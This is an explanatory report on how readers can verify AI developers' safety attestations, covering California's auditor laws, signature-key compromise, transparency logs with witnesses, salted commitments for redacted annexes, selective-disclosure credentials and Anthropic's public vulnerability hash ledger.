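SB 813 lets the agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing suitable metrics and methods. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for ending a designation. The first designations could come later.

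Applicants must supply whatever documents the agency needs to verify their applications. AB 1405 does not set a similar requirement for ordinary registration, so IVO status should be better evidence of competence. In writing its procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, the agency must provide for six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
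- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organization's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The last of these could apply to an IVO that let someone steal its signing key.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its standards, its methods and any relevant changes in its funding or governance. It may redact these reports on the same grounds that SB 53 gives developers. The agency must publish its criteria for designation, but SB 813 does not expressly require it to name the organizations it designates, so a relying party may have to ask the agency whether A is one of them.

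*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and under SB 813 developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. A legislative analysis of AB 1405 in late August 2026 found that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent third-party audits of AI. The lack of a Californian audit certificate for M therefore does not indicate that D has broken the law.

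### Would a registry breed distrust?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at a Senate hearing in July 2025 and still opposed it in late August 2026. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, warned that the registry would lead to audits of uneven or doubtful quality and "breed distrust" without clear state standards. AI software wrote that summary, so the exact words are uncertain. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) confirms the substance, reporting that the Chamber and its allies expected inconsistent audits that could damage trust in both AI and auditing.

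Readers may mistake a place on a state list for proof of an auditor's quality. If two registered auditors examined D by different methods and reached opposite conclusions, readers who had trusted the list might stop trusting careful auditors too.

Supporters replied that standards could develop alongside the registry. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on, and called the bill a good first step. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), argued that the bill would help create standard practices. A 2025 Assembly analysis noted that several firms were already auditing AI hiring tools because of a New York City law, and that developers' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated.

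By 2026, opponents of SB 813 were asking for professionally certified auditors who would face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes their letter and concludes that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and by what standards. The sponsors responded by pairing SB 813 with AB 1405. In a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that together the bills would provide "independent, verified auditors and known standards".

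The final laws only partly deliver this. They include rules on independence and a way to remove auditors for misconduct. But AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and it doesn't require them to pass an exam to join the registry. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a commission to write standards for AI systems, but the final version has the agency write criteria for auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when there is a defined set of expectations to audit against, and that the laws were a small step towards one.

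The Chamber's objection therefore still has force, at least until the agency and industry settle on standards. AB 1405 does require the registry to display a prominent notice that registration is not a state endorsement, but someone who sees a registration number in an advertisement may never visit the registry.

### What a registry entry shows

Companies already use a similar registry, IAF CertSearch, set up by the International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers. It covers management-system certificates, which confirm that an organisation's procedures meet a published standard. One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage their AI work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for this standard.

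Suppose D claims to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Certifier C. The hospital can search CertSearch by D's name or the certificate number. A matching entry shows that C has reported issuing the certificate, which accreditation body oversees C, and whether the certificate is active, suspended or withdrawn. The hospital should then check the certificate's scope. If it covers only customer-support software built at D's Dublin office, it does not apply to the team that trained M. Even a certificate that covers the whole company concerns D's procedures, so it is not evidence that M refused 485 prompts.

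A missing entry is harder to interpret. D may have invented the certificate or have a genuine one from an unaccredited certifier. C may also not have uploaded its data yet, or may have spelled D's name differently. The hospital should ask C directly, using contact details that did not come from D.

CertSearch lists individual certificates, whereas California's registry will list only auditors. An entry for A in 2029 will show that A has registered and that the agency has not removed it. It will not show that A audited D or found D "substantially compliant", which only A can confirm.

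### Stolen keys and a compromised authority

If someone steals D's private key, forged statements will pass the signature check until D discovers the theft and has its certificate revoked, which can take a long time. In 2023 attackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at US government departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016, and its systems still accepted the key at the time of the attack.

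Developers can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without releasing the key. An intruder who controls a connected computer may still be able to make the device sign, so D should also require two people to approve each signature. Timestamps help to separate genuine statements from forgeries if the key is stolen. Someone who steals it in September 2027 can type "10 March 2027" on a false statement, but cannot obtain a timestamp from that day. The hospital can therefore still accept a statement with a March timestamp, and should ask D to use a new key to re-sign any statement without a timestamp.

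When a certificate authority fails, it affects everyone who relies on it. In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue false certificates for Google and other organisations. Investigators later counted at least 531. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month and revoked the false certificates it could find, but did not warn the public. A false Google certificate remained in use until late August, when an Iranian user reported a browser warning. By then users at about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered it.

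The warning came from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own record of the keys to expect for Google's sites. It rejected the certificate even though the chain led to a trusted root. A hospital that keeps the hash of D's key from an earlier contract has the same protection.

DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody could be sure of revoking every false certificate. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting all of the company's certificates, including genuine ones used by some Dutch government websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011. It had passed outside audits and was an official issuer of qualified certificates under the EU rules of the time, so being on a government list does not rule out this kind of failure.

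### Signatures that must outlast their algorithm

A signature can also lose its value if someone finds a weakness in the mathematics behind it. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a hash function widely used for two decades. A signature based on SHA-1 would fit both files, just as D's toy signature fitted both 485 and 366.

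RSA signatures are also at risk from quantum computers, since a sufficiently large one could calculate an RSA private key from its public key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published standards for replacement signature schemes in August 2024, and its draft timetable from that November would phase out RSA signatures by 2035. The replacements need scrutiny too, as Anthropic's July 2026 attack on the candidate scheme HAWK showed.

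These dates matter because people may need safety attestations for many years. The Illinois retention rule could oblige D to keep its audit reports until 2039. If A signed an audit report with RSA in 2028, a dispute over it could therefore arise after RSA signatures have stopped being reliable.

A new timestamp can preserve the evidence if someone obtains it early enough. In 2033, for instance, D or A could have the report, its RSA signature and its original timestamp timestamped together using a newer scheme. A reader in 2039 could then confirm that the signed report already existed in 2033, when forging an RSA signature was still infeasible. The file should also contain the certificates and revocation records from 2028, because the authority that issued them may have closed by then. The Illinois and California laws require companies and auditors to keep their records, but not to renew the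 timestamps on them.

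## Confirming that a statement is unaltered and the same for everyone

A valid signature from a genuine key shows that Developer D signed a particular file, but D may have signed others. Suppose D publishes its statement about Model M on 10 March 2027, reporting 485 refusals. In June, D discovers that the true figure is 435. It signs a corrected file, backdates it to 10 March 2027 and replaces the original at the same web address without telling anyone. Both files pass the signature check. D could also send the 485 version to a hospital and the 435 version to a regulator.

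Two readers with different versions of the statement can discover this by comparing hashes, but the hospital may not know who else has a copy. A transparency log lets readers make this comparison without contacting each other. It is a public list that its operator can only add to, built so that outsiders can detect any change to earlier entries.

### How a transparency log works

D sends the log operator its signed statement, or just a hash of it, and the operator adds this to the log. Suppose D's statement is the sixth of eight entries. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

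```
                    H1-8  (root)
               /            \
        H1-4                    H5-8
       /    \                  /    \
  H1-2        H3-4        H5-6        H7-8
  /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
H1    H2    H3    H4    H5    H6    H7    H8
                              |
                         D's statement
```

H6 is the hash of D's statement, H5-6 is the hash of H5 and H6 together, and so on. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the exact rules. RFCs are the numbered technical documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The operator puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

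The operator then signs a tree head, a short record of the root, the number of entries and usually the time. Some logs call this record a checkpoint. Changing any entry changes the root, so one signature covers the whole log.

The operator shows that D's statement is in the log by supplying an inclusion proof, which here consists of H5, H7-8 and H1-4. The hospital checks the proof as follows.

1. It hashes its own copy of the statement to get H6.
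2. It combines H5 with H6 to get H5-6.
3. It combines H5-6 with H7-8 to get H5-8.
4. It combines H1-4 with H5-8 and compares the result with the root in the signed tree head.

If the hospital's copy differs from the logged one by even a single character, H6 will be wrong and so will every value above it. The hospital doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

A proof for an eight-entry tree needs three hashes because 8 is 2^3, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of every entry's hash would take up about 34 million bytes.

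The operator must also show that it has not rewritten the log since the hospital last looked. When D filed its statement, the log had six entries, and the root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. Suppose the hospital saved that tree head. The operator now supplies a consistency proof consisting of H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The hospital combines H1-4 with H5-6 to reproduce the old root. It then combines H5-6 with H7-8, and the result with H1-4, to reproduce the new root. If the operator had replaced D's statement since then, H5-6 would have changed, and the operator could not supply hashes that reproduce both roots.

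### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can get around both proofs by keeping two logs, one with the 485 version and one with the 435 version, and always showing the hospital the first and the regulator the second. This is called a split view. Both readers receive valid proofs because each log is internally consistent. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that, without further protection, readers have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

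Witnesses provide that protection. A witness is an independent server that stores the last tree head it signed for a log. It adds its signature to a new tree head only after checking a consistency proof from the earlier one, according to Transparency.dev, a site about these logs. A witness that has cosigned the hospital's version of the log will therefore not cosign the regulator's version. An example on pkg.go.dev, a software documentation site, shows a tree head for Google's log of Pixel phone software. The tree head covers 611 entries and carries the log's signature and two from witnesses.

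The number of witnesses matters, because an operator could show each version to a different group of them. Suppose all readers use the same list of n witnesses and accept a tree head only if at least k of them have signed it. An honest witness will sign only one version, but a dishonest one may sign both. With f dishonest witnesses, the operator can collect at most n + f signatures across the two versions, and it needs 2k. Readers are therefore safe from a split view if 2k > n + f. If readers require four signatures from five witnesses, the operator would have to corrupt three witnesses. If they require only three signatures, corrupting one is enough. But requiring four also means readers can't accept new tree heads when two or more witnesses are offline.

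A single cosignature provides little evidence about a log's past. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a log design that relies on witnesses, pointed out that such a cosignature might be the first the witness ever made for that log. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that every entry in the smaller tree is still in the larger one.

The hospital should check for cosignatures before it relies on the statement. If it waits to compare what it received with what other readers received, an attacker who controls its internet connection may be able to block the comparison.

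Public witness services are still new. According to Transparency.dev, Google's team was running test witnesses in April 2026 and still preparing a production witness. Another operator, Geomys, describes its witness in *The Navigli Staging Witness* as a staging instance that may well have bugs.

### Who reads the entries

Witnesses check that the log has only grown, but they do not read the entries, so they would cosign a tree containing a forged statement. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* treats reading the entries as a separate task, and arguably the most important one. Monitors are the people or programs that do it.

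Different monitors can catch different problems with D's statement. Only D can reliably tell whether it authorised an entry in its name, so D should watch the log for signatures it did not make. If someone steals D's key, a forged entry may be the earliest sign. A journalist could watch for a second statement about M that contradicts the first. Neither could tell from the log whether M refused 485 prompts.

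A monitor has to download every entry, even if it only needs D's. Many logs offer a search service, but an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned every match, so an operator could leave out the embarrassing ones. An operator could also hide a new entry by showing a monitor an older tree head. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* recommends checking the times on the witnesses' cosignatures to detect this.

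Downloading every entry in a log can be impractical. NVIDIA wanted to detect misuse of the identity it uses to sign one of its software projects. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that the company's scan of a widely used public log ran about 50 times slower than the log grew, so it could never catch up. A redesigned version of the log lets monitors read entries in batches of 256, which made the scan about a hundred times faster. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes free software that alerts people when their identity appears unexpectedly in that log. Trail of Bits was preparing the software for everyday use because a log offers much less protection if nobody monitors it.

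### Certificate Transparency, Rekor and SCITT

The log NVIDIA scanned is Rekor, one of three relevant systems. All three use similar cryptography, but only one is meant for all kinds of signed statements.

| System | What it records | Protection against split views | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | Specification leaves it to other mechanisms | Chrome and Safari have required it since 2018 |
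| Rekor | Signatures, mostly on software | Witnesses planned for version 2 | Version 1 is the default; version 2 is optional |
| SCITT | Any signed statement | Required, but each service chooses the method | Architecture published June 2026; standard interface not yet final in August |

Certificate Transparency grew out of cases like DigiNotar's. Anyone can search its logs for certificates that name their site. A log's operator gives whoever submits a certificate a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include it. If the operator later cannot prove inclusion, the timestamp is evidence of the broken promise. Browsers use the system's first version and its successors rather than version 2.0, which the IETF published as experimental in RFC 9162. D cannot file a safety statement in these logs, but it can watch them for certificates issued to imitations of its website.

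Rekor belongs to Sigstore, a free signing service that D could use today to sign its statement and record the signature. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that users would move automatically to version 2, which is cheaper to run. Sigstore later decided to keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future" instead. Version 2 and the coming switch to quantum-resistant signatures will both require changes to users' software, and the project may be able to let users make both changes at once.

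Google, which helped launch a library for signing AI models, recommends Sigstore but overstates its protection by claiming that Sigstore's public log makes split views impossible. Publishing a log does not ensure that everyone sees the same one. Sigstore promised witnesses for version 2 "soon" in its announcement, while NVIDIA already lists them as a feature. A relying party should therefore check the tree head for witnesses' cosignatures rather than assume they are there.

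*RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a system designed mainly for software suppliers. SCITT suits safety attestations best because it accepts any type of content, including audit reports. Each SCITT service publishes its rules for accepting statements and records those rules in its own log. After accepting a statement, the service issues a receipt, a signed proof that the log includes the statement, which travels with it. The hospital can check the receipt offline if it has the service's public key. If the statement is too sensitive to send, D can sign and file a hash of it instead.

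RFC 9943 is only a specification, so somebody still has to run a service that AI developers and their readers trust. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the document on a standard interface as awaiting publication in August 2026.

No log can make D file everything it signs. D could file the 485 version and email the 435 version to the regulator. Birkholz and colleagues say relying parties should therefore reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust, but this works only if enough readers insist on receipts. The person who files a statement also need not be its signer, so if the service accepts outside submissions, the hospital can file its own copy of D's signed statement without D's help. D will then find it hard to deny having signed that version.

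### What a timestamp adds

An independent timestamp stops D, or a thief who has D's key, from backdating a statement. It shows only that the file existed by a given date, so D could still write a statement in January and have it timestamped in March.

Timestamps also don't reveal whether a developer prepared more than one statement. On 10 March D could have two statements timestamped, one reporting 485 refusals and the other 435, and later publish whichever was more convenient. The authority sees only hashes and normally does not publish them, so nobody would learn of the second file. A log would show both filings, and a reader could ask D what the other one was.

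Version 1 of Rekor dates its own log entries, but version 2 leaves this to a separate timestamping authority. Sigstore's certificates last only minutes, so a reader needs to know that D signed while its certificate was valid. NVIDIA's software therefore requires a timestamping authority with version 2. In SCITT, the service records when it registered each statement, but D may not have signed its statements in the order they appear. For example, D might sign a correction in May and file it after a statement that it signed in June.

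### Recording corrections, expiry and withdrawal

If D's statement turns out to be wrong, the log cannot delete it, so D has to add a new entry that refers to the old one. Under RFC 9943, an issuer that learns of a change should file a new statement with the same issuer name and the same subject, which is the label that identifies what the statement is about. A reader can then collect everything D has filed about M. An invented history might look like this.

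| Filed | Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2027 | Original: 485 of 500 refused | Hash of the exact model tested; expiry date of 10 March 2028 |
| 4 June 2027 | Correction: 435 of 500 refused | Hash of the March statement; what changed and why |
| 20 September 2027 | Withdrawal: D has changed M's safeguards | Hash of the June statement; date from which it no longer applies |

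Expiry needs no new entry because the signed text includes the expiry date. Corrections and withdrawals each need a new entry, which should come from whoever made the original statement. For example, D cannot withdraw the certificate that Auditor A issued, but it can announce that A has withdrawn it.

Revoking D's signing certificate would be a poor way to withdraw one statement, because it would cast doubt on everything D had signed with that key, including statements that were still correct.

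Making sure that readers see the withdrawal is harder. In October someone could hand the hospital the March statement with its original receipt, and both would pass every check, because the statement is still in the log and an inclusion proof cannot show that no later entry cancels it. To find the withdrawal, the hospital would have to read everything filed since March or rely on a monitor that does.

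D could sign a short notice every week that lists its current statements and expires after seven days. A hospital without an unexpired notice would treat the March statement as unconfirmed, so someone who blocked or hid the withdrawal could mislead the hospital for at most a week. However, a fault in D's signing system could make good statements look doubtful.

### How developers have revised their documents

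Developers already revise their published safety documents, with varying amounts of explanation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for and responds to severe risks. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version with a list of changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the list left out an important change. OpenAI had dropped a general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, which are versions trained further for a particular purpose.

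On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy so that the standard no longer covered some insiders with advanced access to its systems. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic recorded the change in a public changelog as version 2.2 and kept the earlier versions available, so critics could compare the texts and object.

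OpenAI has also supplemented system cards with separate documents, such as the GPT-4o image generation addendum it published in March 2025. This leaves the original text intact, but copies of the card downloaded earlier will not include any mention of the addendum.

A changelog is a developer's own account of what it changed, and Adler's example shows why readers should compare the full texts. They can do this only if someone has kept the old version, and the Illinois act does not require D to keep it online. A relying party should save each version it relies on and have it timestamped. If D has filed the hash of every version in a log, a reader can also confirm that an old copy from an archive is genuine.

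### What a log of hashes reveals

D may hesitate to use a public log even if it files only hashes, because entries usually identify the signer and their timing shows when D was working on something. If D normally files one statement a month and then files nine in a week, a competitor might guess that a launch is near, and a journalist might suspect a failed test. If Auditor A files an entry with the subject "Developer D, Model N" before D has announced Model N, the entry reveals that the model exists. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who combines a log with related records may be able to work out the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. Even a bare list of hashes, such as the one Anthropic published for its withheld vulnerability reports, shows how many documents exist.

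Outsiders can sometimes recover the content too. If D always uses the same wording and changes only the number of refusals, from 0 to 500, there are 501 possible statements. Anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Valsorda avoided plain hashes of email addresses in his log for the same reason. D can prevent such guessing by adding a secret random value, called a salt, before hashing.

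Hiding the filer is harder, because monitors need the name to find D's entries. Valsorda's log replaces each email address with a pseudonym that only the operator can compute, using a secret key. Anyone who already knows an address can ask the operator for its pseudonym and a proof that it is correct, but nobody can extract the full list of users from the log. Pseudonyms would do little to hide D, whose name everyone already knows. Slides from KTH, a Swedish university, describe the privacy of people who submit entries to Sigsum as only "mostly preserved".

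D could hide its timing by filing on a fixed schedule, using a dummy hash in any week when it has nothing to record. Readers would then learn less from a burst of filings, but they could no longer tell whether an unexplained hash was a dummy or a second version of the statement about M.

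## Checking a redacted statement against the full one

A signature on Developer D's full annex cannot be verified against a redacted copy. Signing the redacted copy separately would not show a hospital whether the visible paragraphs match the full version, or whether D has since rewritten the hidden ones. D can address both problems by publishing a commitment to each part of the annex before redacting anything. A commitment fixes the hidden content when D publishes it and lets people check that content if D later reveals it.

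### How a commitment works

The simplest commitments need only a hash function and a secret random salt.

1. D puts the salt in front of the hidden text and hashes the two together.
2. D publishes the hash in a signed statement.
3. To open the commitment later, D reveals the text and the salt.
4. A reader hashes them and compares the result with the hash D published.

To swap the text after step 2, D would need to find a different text and salt with the same hash, which a collision-resistant hash function makes infeasible.

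The salt protects text that people could guess. Suppose D redacts an operation count and publishes an unsalted hash of it. A competitor knows that the count lies between 10^25 and 10^27 and that D gives three significant digits. That leaves 1,800 possible values, 900 for each power of ten. A laptop can hash them all in well under a second, and the competitor can find the count by checking which hash matches the published one.

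A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and the competitor would have to try them with each count. At a billion billion attempts a second, trying every salt with just one count would take about 10 trillion years.

Carlini and colleagues say that the hashes in their April 2026 post rely on pre-image resistance, the difficulty of working backwards from a hash. This is not enough to protect short or predictable text, because someone can hash guesses until one matches. The hashes in the post cover vulnerability reports and working attack code, which are much harder to guess than a number.

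D should also use salts of a fixed length. Suppose the salt ends in "c" and the hidden text is "15 harmful answers". The hash covers "…c15 harmful answers", so D could later claim that the salt ended in "c1" and the text was "5 harmful answers", and the hash would still match. *MetamorphicLog.Commitment*, the documentation for the metamorphic_log software library, prevents this by requiring a secret value of exactly 32 bytes.

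### Developer D's annex, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose D's annex has six paragraphs, and D now wants to publish three of them.

| Paragraph | Content | What D publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How D chose the 500 prompts | Text and salt |
| 2 | The prompts | Hash only; "hazardous prompts; public safety" |
| 3 | The result: 485 refusals and 15 answers | Text and salt |
| 4 | The 15 answers in full | Hash only; "hazardous answers; public safety" |
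| 5 | Operations used in each stage of training | Hash only; "training method; trade secret" |
| 6 | Who marked the answers, and how | Text and salt |

D generates six salts and hashes each paragraph with its own salt. It lists the six hashes in order in its main statement and signs that statement. For a very long annex, D could arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree and sign only the root.

The hospital checks the signature on the list, then hashes paragraphs 1, 3 and 6 with their salts. If D changed 485 to 495 after signing, paragraph 3 would no longer match its hash on the list. The hospital can also see that three paragraphs are missing, and where they belong. If D has to show paragraph 5 to a court in 2029, the court can check that the text is what D committed to in March 2027.

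Each paragraph needs a different salt. If D used the same salt throughout, publishing paragraph 1 would reveal the salt for paragraph 5. A competitor who could predict the wording of paragraph 5 could then find its numbers by guessing. If each number had 1,800 possible values, finding two would take at most 1,800 × 1,800, or 3.24 million, guesses, which a laptop can try in seconds.

Before signing, D has to decide how finely to divide the annex into units that can be hidden. If the units are whole paragraphs, D must hide a paragraph to hide one number. Smaller units keep more text visible but make misleading cuts easier. If D could hide single words, it could publish "the 15 answers were [hidden] harmless", and readers might not guess that the missing word was "not".

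Hashes also reveal less than black bars, which show roughly how long the hidden text is and sometimes leave it in the file. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with text still under the bars, and reporters recovered it by copying and pasting. If a salted hash replaces the text, the file no longer contains the text and it can't be recovered this way.

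However, the hashes don't show that paragraph 4 contains the 15 answers, because D could have hashed a blank page. They also don't show that Auditor A read the same annex. To establish that, A would need the full text and all six salts to recompute the hashes and sign the same list. This would fill a gap in the Illinois act, which doesn't require D to show that the copy it keeps is the one it redacted. D would have to keep the salts as carefully as the text, because nobody can open a commitment without its salt.

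### SD-JWT and BBS credentials

Existing formats for selective-disclosure credentials support this kind of redaction. An issuer signs a set of items, a holder chooses which items to show, and a verifier checks them. A could issue its audit certificate in this form, with D as the holder and the hospital as the verifier.

SD-JWT works much like D's annex. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines this IETF standard for signed data in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. The issuer replaces each item that the holder may hide with a salted hash, then signs the result. It also gives the holder a "disclosure" for each item, containing the salt and the value. The holder sends the verifier the signed part and whichever disclosures it chooses. The verifier hashes each disclosure and looks for that hash in the signed part.

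Fett and colleagues require a different salt for each item and recommend 128 random bits. Even a tiny item needs a salt. In their example of a person's contact details, one field records only whether the phone number is verified, true or false, so without a salt anyone could find the answer in two guesses. A "pass" or "fail" in an audit certificate would be just as easy to guess.

The issuer, A, decides which items the holder, D, can hide. D would probably rather show A's praise than its reservations, so A could make its conclusion, its reservations, the hash of the model and the expiry date permanently visible. D could then hide only the confidential findings.

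Some features that protect people's privacy could mislead readers of a safety statement. An issuer may add decoys, which are hashes that correspond to no item, to hide the number of items. The hospital could not then tell a decoy from a hidden finding, or check that D had explained every redaction. Verifying software also skips any list entry that arrives without its disclosure. If A lists three findings and D withholds the second, the software will output a list of two with no visible gap. A can guard against this by stating the number of findings in a field that D cannot hide.

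BBS signatures let the holder hide more. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), describes a scheme in which the issuer makes a single signature over all the items, and its size stays the same however many there are. The holder keeps this signature private and gives each verifier a new zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature covering the disclosed items. The proof does not reveal what the other items contain, and verifiers cannot tell from the proofs whether they have seen the same credential before.

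| What D may want to hide | SD-JWT | BBS |
|---|---|---|
| The content of chosen items | Yes, if the issuer allows it | Yes |
| The number of hidden items | Only with decoys | No; the proof grows with each hidden item |
| That two readers were shown the same credential | No | Yes, unless a disclosed item identifies it |
| An exact figure, while proving that it exceeds a threshold | No | Only with extensions |

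The third row matters to someone who shows an identity card in many places and does not want to be tracked. For D's certificate, preventing copies from being linked is a drawback, because the hospital and a regulator may want to confirm that they received parts of the same document. With SD-JWT, they can compare the signed part, which is identical in every copy. With BBS, A would have to include a certificate number, and readers would have to insist on seeing it.

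A later IRTF draft provides a basis for the extensions in the last row. It lets a holder commit to a hidden item and prove that the issuer signed that item. D could then add a proof that its operation count exceeds 10^26, but the draft leaves designing such proofs to other specifications.

SD-JWT is currently the better choice for an audit certificate because it is a finished standard. In April 2025, W3C, the web standards body, was still seeking at least two independent implementations of each feature of its BBS format. A large quantum computer could also forge BBS signatures. An SD-JWT issuer can choose a quantum-resistant scheme, which matters if people may consult the certificate in 2039.

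### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

Anthropic already uses commitments on a large scale. On 22 May 2026 it opened a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its Claude models had found in open-source software. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic (2026). Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of the details of one finding. Anthropic reveals more about each finding as it reports the flaw to maintainers and gives them time to fix it.

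| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers | Hash and commitment date |
| After it sends them the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, type of flaw and identifier, with a link to the details |

Anthropic says it never removes a hash. It marks an entry as withdrawn if, for example, it retracts the finding or edits the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. If it withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, readers see only a crossed-out hash and a date, so they can't tell a mistaken finding from a corrected typo. In late summer 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 245 withdrawals among 2,736 entries, or 9% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

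Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how an outsider can check a revealed finding.

1. Download the JSON file from the finding's page. It contains the project, title, description, severity ratings and other details. Fields that Anthropic did not know or did not commit to contain the word "null".
2. Make sure the file has its fields in alphabetical order, no spaces or line breaks between them, and UTF-8 text encoding. The version displayed on the web page is spaced out for reading and would give a different hash.
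3. Compute the SHA-3-512 hash and compare it with the ledger entry.

For the third step, an outsider should use a copy of the ledger saved before Anthropic revealed the finding, because Anthropic controls the site and could replace a document and its hash together. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the data behind each dated version of the page, so anyone who saved the hash for 2 November can detect later changes to that day's data.

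No outsider appears to have published the results of recomputing these hashes. The check takes only minutes, so some people may have done it without reporting what they found. Garrity's published analyses compare the ledger's counts and dates. He found, for example, that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202. Recomputing hashes would not explain that difference, because a hash can confirm the details of a finding but not a total.

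### What one opened entry shows

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) is the page for a memory error in c-blosc2, a data compression library. Its timeline shows how much depends on Anthropic's own records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March | Anthropic's report goes to the maintainer, who releases a fix the same day |
| 9 April | Date of Anthropic's commitment |
| 22 May | Anthropic opens the ledger |
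| 17 August | Date on which Anthropic says it revealed the finding |

The commitment came 13 days after the fix. By then anyone could have studied the repaired code and written a description of the flaw, so the hash is not evidence that Anthropic found it first. The maintainer's copy of the March report would be much better evidence.

The ledger also did not exist on 9 April, so no outsider could have seen the hash there that day. Anthropic acknowledges that commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, although it had said in May that the hashes would allow a finding's existence and commitment date to "be proved". An outsider can safely date an entry only from the earliest copy of the ledger saved by someone other than Anthropic. Reveal dates have a similar problem, because Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger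 only in bulk and that these dates did not match the days findings appeared.

The opened file also contains little detail. Its description is one sentence long, and six of its 15 fields are null, including those for the flaw's location, the technical details and the steps to reproduce it. The hash therefore committed Anthropic to the claim that a particular filter in c-blosc2 had a memory error, but not to any demonstration of it.

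The file has no salt field either. To guess its contents before August, someone would have needed the exact title and description, the second at which Anthropic created the record, and an eight-character code in the identifier. That would be difficult, but the protection depends on how predictable each record is. A random salt would protect every record equally, however short its description.

### Commitments that stay closed

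Until D opens a commitment, outsiders know only that D published a hash. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". D also decides whether to open the commitment, so if paragraph 4 would be embarrassing, D can refuse to reveal the text or claim to have lost the salt.

It can be hard to tell when a commitment is overdue, as with Anthropic's findings. Carlini and colleagues set themselves a 135-day limit, but it runs from the day Anthropic reported each flaw, and outsiders do not know those dates. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic said it would reveal the details "after a fix is in place", but a fix might never be made. On 17 July 2026 the post by Carlini and colleagues still listed Anthropic's 15 hashes without any of the documents, which does not show that Anthropic had missed a deadline.

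Anthropic's ledger of vulnerabilities has similar problems. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) reported on 9 June that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being disclosed, and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Anthropic did not update the ledger again until late August. The company may still have followed its policy, which allows 14-day extensions, generally delays full technical details until 45 days after a fix, and lets it adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. These exceptions make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a delay is permitted.

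D could avoid this confusion by including in its signed statement a date for revealing each hidden paragraph. It might promise to reveal paragraph 5 on 10 March 2030, when the training details would be less useful to competitors. If nothing appeared that day, the hospital would know D had broken its promise. The date should fall before March 2032, when Illinois law would allow D to delete the redacted text.

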